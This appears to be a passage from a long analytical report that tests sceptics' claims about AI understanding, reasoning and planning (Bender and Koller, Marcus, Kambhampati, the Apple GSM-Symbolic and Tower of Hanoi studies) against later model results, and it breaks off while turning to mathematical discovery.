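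Someone who says that AI lacks understanding may mean that its words don't refer to things in the world, or that it doesn't consciously grasp what they mean. Neither claim alone implies that AI will fail at any task. A person can believe that the word "bear" in a chatbot's answer does not refer to bears and still follow its advice about them. A forecaster who uses "understanding" in either sense also has to claim that machines without reference, or without consciousness, will fail at some task.

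### The Chinese room and the octopus

Searle aimed his 1980 paper at programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of his examples, a man is served a badly burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, and the program has to say whether he ate it. Searle granted that a program might answer such questions perfectly. He stipulated that the answers from his Chinese room were "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers.

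Some critics replied that the man in the room does not understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rule book, does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand a word. Others suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera, and Searle said this would only give the man more symbols to process. The room gives the same replies whichever side is right, so no chatbot, however good, could show that Searle was wrong.

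Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, took more of a risk in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between what people say and what they intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn this relation. In their example, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns of the conversation without seeing the islands, and eventually poses as one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but then the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to use some sticks for defence. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to say.

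They also tried two prompts on GPT-2. It gave no useful advice about the bear and could not complete "Three plus five equals". They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained on language alone.

OpenAI had already published a counterexample when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. GPT-3, trained only on text, answered every two-digit addition problem correctly in a test that included some solved examples in the prompt. Bender and Koller can still maintain that GPT-3 did not learn meaning as they define it. But then a system can add without learning meaning in that sense, and it may be able to do many other things without it too.

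Missing reference might have subtler effects. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of responses that models and people gave to 354 words. For abstract words, the strongest models' responses correlated with people's at about 0.37, while people's responses correlated with each other at about 0.92. Larger models were not consistently closer to people. This difference does not show that the models do worse at any task that uses those words.

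### Hofstadter on translation

Hofstadter made a fuller forecast in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, an essay in The Atlantic in January 2018. He asked the program for a French translation of a passage about a couple who have two of everything, including his car and her car. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show whose car is whose. A translator who saw the point would have added "à lui" and "à elle". Hofstadter concluded that the program was bypassing understanding.

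He saw no reason in principle why machines could not one day translate jokes, novels and poems superbly. But he thought they would do so only when they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are", which he believed was extremely far away.

In June 2022 Hofstadter still found GPT-3 hollow. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it had answered October 2016. A year later he told an interviewer that it is "a very traumatic experience" when some of your core beliefs start collapsing. He said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He still disliked some of the models' writing, and in July 2023 he published a critique of an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice, which he thought sounded nothing like him.

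His change of mind is evidence of how much the models had improved, but it does not show whether his forecast was right. Machines have since matched professional translators on news and social media posts in several languages, apparently without humanlike emotions or experiences. Their translations of novels and poems would need to be tested separately.

### Marcus's list

Marcus's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, showed short prompts with GPT-2's continuations, which other people could rerun. GPT-2 counted two trophies plus one more as five, and continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus answered that "prediction does not equal understanding". He praised GPT-2's fluency but thought its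 failures were a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

GPT-3 came out later that year with about a hundred times as many parameters. Marcus and Davis (2020) published six new failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, the prompt described somebody pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court, and nobody objected. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more".

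Failures like these are hard to interpret because the models were continuing a text, which does not always mean giving the correct answer. In an informal trial described in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a user had GPT-3 play the physicist Stephen Hawking and asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each. GPT-3, as Hawking, answered eight, then wrote the user's next line, which corrected him and gave the answer as three. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that psychologists distinguish a capacity from its expression on a particular occasion, since a child may fail a test because she misunderstands the question. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that rewording a prompt often helps, but objected that users cannot know in advance which wording will work. Their objection is fair if understanding means robust competence.

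In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retested the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*. He described a cycle in which a critic finds trivial tasks that a new model fails and says they require true intelligence, then a bigger model does them and the critic finds others. Alexander expected the pattern to continue, and had bet a reader that it would hold for image generators. He conceded that this did not prove Marcus wrong, since programmers could fix one complaint after another about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, without giving it anything like human intelligence. But he argued that errors which disappear in the next model are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

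| Prompts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 had failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | 5 to 7 correct, depending on strictness |
| 6 that the first GPT-3 had failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | 4 correct, 1 half right, 1 wrong |
| Marcus and Davis's full set, 157 tests | GPT-3, 2020 version | 71 successes, 16 flawed, 70 failures |
| 80 prompts from the full set | GPT-3, 2022 version | 40 successes, 8 flawed, 32 failures |
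| The 9 and the 6 together | GPT-4, 2023 | 15 correct |

The fourth row comes from *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022), which found that the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent. Davis and Marcus noted that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly gave seven as the answer to six frogs minus two plus three, but in 2022 it gave five. Retesting only failures also exaggerates progress when answers vary by chance. A model with a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would, without any improvement, get an average of three out of six earlier failures right on a second try, and at least four right about a third of the time.

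The full set was also a poor measure of progress. Marcus and Davis (2020) explained in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that they had dropped any prompts that a game based on GPT-3 handled well, and they called their totals "essentially meaningless". Marking the answers also took judgement. In 2022 they failed one that was "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork" to eat soup.

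GPT-4's result is the most striking, although it comes from one user's informal test, described in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. Several readers suspected contamination, since the prompts had been on the web for years. But the web pages mostly gave the wrong continuations, so copying them would not have helped. A reader also reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

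### Marcus's reply

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He thought they still lacked cognitive models of the world, and that correcting their errors on particular sentences did not change this. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. A forecast that a system will make some mistakes is almost sure to come true, as would the same forecast about a person.

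A few days later, Marcus made a more informative forecast in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, putting the odds that scaling existing kinds of networks would lead to AGI and reliable reasoning at less than 20 per cent. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. The test's weakness is that only size may change. Developers have since added training on human feedback, images and step-by-step reasoning, so even a model that answered every question about a film would not meet it. Alexander's own test had a similar problem, because OpenAI had also trained the newer GPT-3 to follow instructions.

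The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters...*, doubted that each new model would avoid its predecessor's blunders. He added that even avoiding them would not show that the models were approaching AGI. That may be true, but the reruns could test only his doubt about the blunders.

In February 2025, Marcus gave the free version of ChatGPT tasks such as making a table of American states, and found errors. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, the writer Benjamin Todd reported that he had tried the same tasks on o1, a reasoning model OpenAI sold by subscription, and saw none of those errors. Marcus wrote in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that his goalposts had not shifted since 2019 and that he still blamed the lack of world models. But the everyday blunders he offered as symptoms have become much rarer, as the rise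 in SimpleBench scores suggests.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a more specific failure, in which a model explains a concept correctly and then misuses it. For example, GPT-4o clearly described an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked about the poem, it identified the error. The term "Potemkin" refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to hide that there is nothing behind them.

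Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so examiners need only a small set of questions S, which the paper calls a keystone. For any interpretation f that a person might hold,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

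An exam is a valid test of people's understanding if anyone who misunderstands the concept would get at least one question wrong. A model may misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, so it can answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the concept. In that case, the exam is not a valid test of the model's understanding.

The experiment used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had correctly defined. They failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing an example under given constraints and when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a separate test, models judged examples they had produced.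 GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in fewer than 2 per cent.

A critical review, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. This is a serious gap, because the argument depends on people not failing in this way, and many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the objection by showing that later answers improved only modestly when they required some correct applications as well as a definition. The review also halves all the failure rates to undo a doubling, but according to Mancoridis and colleagues' paper, only the rates for judging examples were doubled.

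Later work has found similar gaps in tasks with clearer answers. In *PotARCin* (2026), models inferred a rule for transforming coloured grids and wrote it as a program, so a computer could check the answer. Even when the program was correct, the models frequently contradicted it in other tasks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models use what they know about other people's beliefs. On one benchmark, a Llama model correctly identified what a character knew 99.4 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of questions about how the character would behave and how to judge that behaviour. The gap was much smaller on a second benchmark and reversed for one model on a third, and changes in method recovered part of the lost accuracy. A good explanation is therefore weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person,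 though how much weaker depends on the model and the task.

### Looking inside the models

Some researchers look for an internal model directly. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They didn't show it a board or tell it the rules. A second network could read the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the model, with an error rate below 2 per cent. When the team changed those numbers to flip a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the representation to make its predictions.

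Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result for a commercial model in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". After the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Internal models can also be badly wrong. In 2024 Vafa and other colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly all the routes it produced were valid, but the map implied by its directions contained streets that do not exist. When the team closed 1 per cent of the real streets, which a driver who knew the city would have driven around, the share of valid routes fell to 67 per cent.

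These experiments count against the claim that language models learn only correlations between words. They also support part of Marcus's diagnosis, since a faulty internal model can go unnoticed until something changes. The useful question is how accurately a model represents a particular subject, and researchers can test that by changing the conditions, such as by closing a street in a navigation task.

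### Turning the complaint into a forecast

Saying that a system "does not understand" is a forecast only if the speaker also names a task that systems without understanding will fail. Bender and Koller did this with their addition problem, and readers could check the answer within months. The forecaster also has to say which systems the claim covers and whether it still applies after developers add images or a new kind of training. Marcus's test for GPT-10 illustrates the problem with leaving out these details.

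A forecast's pass mark matters as much as its task. One embarrassing answer proves little, so the forecast should give a failure rate and compare it with people's failure rate on the same questions. Judges need new questions, several wordings of each, and a record of every result, including correct answers.

A critic who thinks models lack a working picture of everyday life could predict, for example, that no public model will match the average adult before 2029 on 500 unpublished questions about household mishaps. Each question would come in four wordings, and a person or model would get credit only for answering all four correctly. This forecast could turn out wrong, and a less confident critic could give it a lower probability. Someone who means only that machines don't consciously understand what they write has no reason to make such a prediction.

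## Reasoning: planning, puzzles and step-by-step deduction

A forecast that AI will stall because it cannot reason looks easier to test than one about understanding. A program can check a plan or a sum without anyone having to settle what the machine grasps. But people use the word "reasoning" for at least three things:

- *Correct answers*: the system reaches the right result on problems that take several steps.
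- *Valid procedure*: each step follows from the steps before it, so the result does not depend on luck, memory or a shortcut.
- *Transfer*: the system does either of these on problems unlike the ones in its training data.

A pupil who has memorised the answer to a long division can give it correctly without knowing the procedure. A pupil who can do every division in the textbook may still not know what to do with one in an unfamiliar story. Someone can also follow a valid procedure for two hundred steps, slip once and get the wrong answer.

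Critics of early language models mostly pointed to wrong answers, such as GPT-2's count of trophies. As scores rose, they focused more on how models reached their answers and whether their skills carried over to new problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, defined logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a "novel" goal, with "novel" added to rule out memorised solutions and imitation of familiar steps. The distinction is sensible, but it makes forecasts harder to score, because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained.

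### Marcus's wall

Marcus made his best-known forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, the method behind today's language models. Marcus argued that it would be only a tiny part of what trustworthy AI requires. He repeated that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and added that the scaling laws might not hold forever. Studies of models larger than GPT-3 already showed scaling starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

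Marcus thought the missing ability was *symbol manipulation*, storing information as symbols and applying rules that work whatever the symbols stand for. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program sets x to 14, and the same rule works for any value of y. In his account, a neural network estimates the answer from similar examples, so it often gets the answer wrong when it has seen nothing similar. One piece of evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. A program built entirely on symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of three to one.

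So Marcus was already writing about transfer in 2022, and he traces the argument back to a paper he published in 1998.

Marcus recommended keeping neural networks and combining them with symbol manipulation in *hybrids*. He counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it pairs networks with a conventional search. He also remarked that the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network look a lot like symbols. A definition this broad makes the forecast hard to refute, since almost any successful system will contain something that qualifies.

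The essay also sets no date or test for its claim. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That is a safer claim than the one in the essay's title, because deep learning could make enormous progress without reaching AGI.

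### Planning with blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made the more testable claim that language models cannot plan. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. His group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes Blocksworld problems, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time and a program can check every move.

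The early results supported him. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that neither GPT-3 nor BLOOM, another large model of the time, solved any problem with five blocks. In a preliminary test, people's success rate at finding the shortest plan was 70 per cent. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 but fell short on most of the tests.

The group also disguised the problems. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but replaces the names of actions and relations with misleading words, so the solver might have to "attack" an object instead of picking it up. Another version uses random strings. Conventional planning programs ignore what names mean, so the disguise does not affect them. Language models before late 2024 solved at best a few per cent of the problems with misleading words and none with random strings.

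OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than earlier models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8 per cent of the 600 ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading words and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. It lost nearly half its accuracy when the words changed, which would not happen to a solver that relied only on the rules. Its accuracy also fell quickly on 110 harder problems that were not disguised. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Kambhampati's group compared it with Fast Downward, a conventional planner. Fast Downward solved all the disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took well over a minute.

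Kambhampati had always accepted that language models could help with planning. In his LLM-Modulo framework, a language model proposes plans, and separate programs check them and send back the errors. He denied that the model could both propose and check plans by itself.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, which they later extended to a 2026 model. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task.

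| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, and it solved only 6 per cent fewer when names were replaced with random strings. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the domains despite the disguise, for example by noticing that the rules describe pushing boxes around a grid, so memory may have helped it there. But in the four domains that it never recognised, it still solved 134 tasks with random strings, compared with 141 with ordinary names.

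Gemini's lead is uneven. The conventional planners solved all 45 elevator tasks, while Gemini solved 36. LAMA solved more than twice as many planetary rover tasks as Gemini. The language models also used far more computing power, and conventional planners are designed to produce only valid plans.

Kambhampati was right about the models he first tested. GPT-4.1, released in 2025 without training in step-by-step reasoning, still solved almost nothing. His claim is false for later models unless "language model" excludes models trained to reason. His group did class o1 separately, as a "large reasoning model", but that makes his forecast depend on what people call the models rather than on what they can do.

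### Sums with an irrelevant detail

PlanBench changes the words in a problem but keeps its structure. Mirzadeh and colleagues did the same with arithmetic. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

In another version, they added a statement that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

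| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that changing the numbers in a problem hurt performance more than changing the names. They suggested that language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

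The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. With only 100 original questions, a score of 95 per cent has a margin of error of about four points on either side, which is more than the drop for o1-preview. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open models, allowing for differences in question difficulty, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers on average, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. When the team reworded the worked examples in the prompt, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change with any of the four new wordings.

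In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that their results would not be significant under a test that other critics had proposed, but argued that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. This defence is poor because their claim rests partly on drops of a few points.

Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant statements, which lowered scores by almost 20 points even for the best model. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant statement mostly did not help. The models seem to have learned that every number in a school problem has a use, which is usually true.

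Children learn this too. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most added the numbers, but that doesn't show that they will never be able to reason. Some of the Apple questions are also strange enough to mislead an adult. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them.

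The table does not show whether this weakness is permanent. The best models of 2026 have matched people on the similar traps in SimpleBench.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. The best-known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, this takes at least

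2<sup>N</sup> − 1

moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution. The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move counted as failure. The team took 25 answers per model at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.

| Discs | Fewest moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded |
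| 7 | 127 | Claude succeeded less than 80 per cent of the time |
| 8 | 255 | Claude almost always failed; DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent |
| 9 | 511 | DeepSeek-R1 almost always failed |
| 10 | 1,023 | Claude failed, typically within the first 100 moves or so |

The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest. The reasoning models also started to write less before answering as they neared the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

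One of several replies to the paper was that the models had run out of output tokens. This can explain failures with 12 or more discs, but not the collapse at eight. If a move takes about ten tokens, the 4,095 moves for 12 discs need about 41,000, and the prompt also required complete lists of moves in the models' thinking. The 255 moves for eight discs need only about 2,500 tokens. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with more than 12 discs and pointed out that with eight discs the first illegal move usually came after about 40 moves.

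A better objection is that small mistakes add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of completing L moves is

p<sup>L</sup>

A model that chooses the right move 99.5 per cent of the time would solve the puzzle in 86 per cent of attempts with five discs, 53 per cent with seven and 8 per cent with nine. Its ability to choose each move stays the same, so a solver that follows the right procedure with occasional slips should show a sharp collapse as discs are added.

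*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports a larger test, in which newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted nine kinds of puzzle. Their accuracy again dropped sharply. The paper argues that if a system were genuinely reasoning, its accuracy would decline gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But the paper also gives the formula above, which produces a collapse without any change in how the system works.

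The formula does not fit Claude exactly. At the error rate implied by solving 79 per cent of the seven-disc puzzles, it would solve about 62 per cent with eight discs, but it solved almost none. It must have either made mistakes more often in longer puzzles or stopped working them out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a more detailed account of how small random errors accumulate. That account fits the collapse on a version of the puzzle with shuffled disc labels, which prevent models from reciting a memorised solution.

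Shojaee and colleagues answered that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they ran it with no randomness in its choice of words. This rules out unlucky word choices as the main cause, but not errors in the computation before each choice, which happen whether or not the choice is random.

Two experiments split the puzzle into smaller parts, with different results. In one, described by The Decoder, Spanish researchers divided the task for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved the puzzle with seven discs but still failed at eight. In the other, in November 2025, a team at the company Cognizant used an ordinary program that prompted a small language model for one move at a time. The program supplied the rule for choosing each move and accepted a move only after enough repeated answers agreed. The system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The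 model could apply the rule, but it needed outside help to do so reliably.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out a worse flaw in the river puzzle, where some instances were impossible to solve. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, so every model failed. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these instances. They note that models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve, and suggest that larger examples of this puzzle are rare on the web. The failures with three pairs are better evidence of a problem with transfer than the Tower of Hanoi results, because a model has few chances to make mistakes in 11 moves.

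### People, code and hybrids

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus welcomed the Apple results but conceded that the argument has a weakness, since many people also make mistakes with eight discs. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers, and that an AI which fails for human reasons is not good enough. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's lead authors, told him that the models did no better even when the prompt gave them the solution procedure and they only had to follow it. Mirzadeh took this as a sign that the models' process is not logical.

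Mirzadeh's answer is about procedure, while Marcus is concerned with reliability. A person who loses track after 40 moves may still be able to reason, so Marcus's standard is one for engineering. The experiment with the supplied procedure is more relevant, but its result for the Tower of Hanoi could simply be because the models already knew the procedure, which is in many textbooks. The team got the same result with the less familiar checkers puzzle, which makes memory a less likely explanation than trouble carrying out the steps.

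Models do far better at the Tower of Hanoi when they can write a program instead of listing the moves. According to *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were very accurate at writing programs that solve the puzzle with 15 discs. The programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the full solution has 32,767 moves. The comment also argues that the length of a solution is a bad measure of difficulty, because the puzzle needs many moves but almost no thought about each.

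Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared a model using tools to a student using software in an integration exam. They are right that reciting a famous program is not evidence of transfer, but it does show that the models could state the correct procedure, so the difficulty was in carrying it out.

Whether the success with code supports Marcus's forecast depends on what counts as a hybrid. A language model that writes a program and runs it combines a neural network with symbol manipulation, as AlphaGo does. In 2025 he described this as supplementing the models' weaknesses "with outside symbolic code" and added that even this was unreliable. The You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that systems with reasoning steps and tools had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", which is another name for hybrids. He has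 a fair claim to be right about tools, because an interpreter does the exact calculation instead of the network.

The claim is much weaker for reasoning models without tools. A neural network generates every symbol these models write, and no separate program applies the rules. Developers often train them on problems whose answers a program can check, but that program is not part of the finished system. Corrêa and colleagues turned tools off, so their results are evidence that a neural network can learn to plan without a symbolic component. Even if the written steps count as symbol manipulation, deep learning acquired the ability through more training, which Marcus doubted it could do.

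Kambhampati's advice has held up better than his forecast. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 planning tasks, and a user cannot tell from the text of a plan whether it works. Checking the plan with a separate program, as in LLM-Modulo, solves this problem. Kambhampati told Marcus in 2025 that language models' failure to learn an algorithm reliably was not "a complete deal killer" for using them.

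### Which claims still hold

The published results do not cover the newest models. The planning test includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the test with nine puzzles includes GPT-5 Pro, but neither includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The re-test of GSM-Symbolic used only models from the original study. It is therefore uncertain how the best models of late 2026 would score on these tests, though it would be surprising if they did worse than their predecessors.

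The claim that language models cannot reach correct answers to problems with many steps is already false. A narrower claim, that they cannot do so without training in step-by-step reasoning, still fits the evidence from planning. This training also helps when a problem uses unfamiliar words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models consistently beat ordinary ones on both plain Blocksworld and a version disguised with such words. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised problem.

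The claim that models cannot reliably follow a long procedure on their own has held up better, but it concerns error rates rather than a fixed limit. GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps, far longer than the 255-move solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to produce. Anyone who forecasts that the weakness will last therefore has to specify the procedure's length and whether the model may use code. Marcus's point that conventional algorithms cost less to run and are more dependable for well-defined problems still holds, but AI systems can use those algorithms.

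Claims about whether AI can transfer its reasoning to new problems are the hardest to settle. Replacing the names in a problem with random strings once reduced every language model's score to zero, but it now barely lowers the scores of the best models tested. Critics can reply that the structure of the problems was still familiar, and benchmarks such as ARC-AGI try to vary the structure too. AI systems have also found computer-checkable proofs of open problems in mathematics, so at least some of their valid reasoning leads to results that were not in the training data. Anyone who still expects AI to stall for lack of transfer needs to specify beforehand which changes make a problem new.

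## Original ideas: forecasts about mathematical discovery

Another forecast is that AI can recombine what people already know but cannot discover anything new. Its proponents usually say AI lacks originality or insight. Mathematics is a good test of this forecast because experts agree on which problems are open, and programs can check proofs.

### Penrose on insight

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no program could reproduce mathematical insight. He started from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let F be a set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

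Suppose a set of rules, F, captures every method of proof mathematicians use. Penrose argued that mathematicians who trust F can see that its Gödel sentence, G(F), is true, although F cannot prove it, so F does not capture all their methods. Because a program that proves theorems amounts to a set of rules like F, he concluded that no program can do everything a mathematician can.

Critics reply that mathematicians know only that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that much too. To know that G(F) is true, they would have to know that F is consistent, which nobody could check for rules complicated enough to describe a human brain.

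Even if Penrose was right, his argument implies little about performance. He expected a long enough interrogation to reveal that a robot was not conscious, but the argument does not identify a task that the robot would fail. It cannot rule out a machine proof of any particular theorem, because a program that lists all possible proofs in order of length will eventually reach a proof of every provable theorem. In practice the list is far too long to search, so a mathematician needs some sense of which steps are promising. Dreyfus had grouped theorem proving with chess and Go for much the same reason, in cases where no mechanical procedure was available.

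### Patel's question and Wolf's essay

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why models that had memorised almost everything people know hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprints the question. According to the writer Noah Carl, Amodei wasn't sure why they hadn't but expected scaling to change that. The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but by February 2025 he was less sure.

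People miss connections too. Millions had seen maps of the Atlantic without wondering whether the continents had drifted apart. But no person has read as much as a language model, so Patel's question was fair, and in early 2025 the sceptics had the stronger argument.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the sceptical case in an early 2025 essay, "The Einstein AI Model". Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* summarises his view that models only fill in gaps between known facts. He warned that unless research changed, it would produce "yes-men on servers" and no new Einstein. For Wolf, originality meant asking questions that nobody else had thought of or dared to ask. Fortune (2025) reported that June that he considered mastering Go impressive but inventing the game a bigger challenge.

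### From olympiad problems to Erdős problems

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Each solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The answers were already known, so the results were evidence of mathematical skill but not of the ability to make discoveries.

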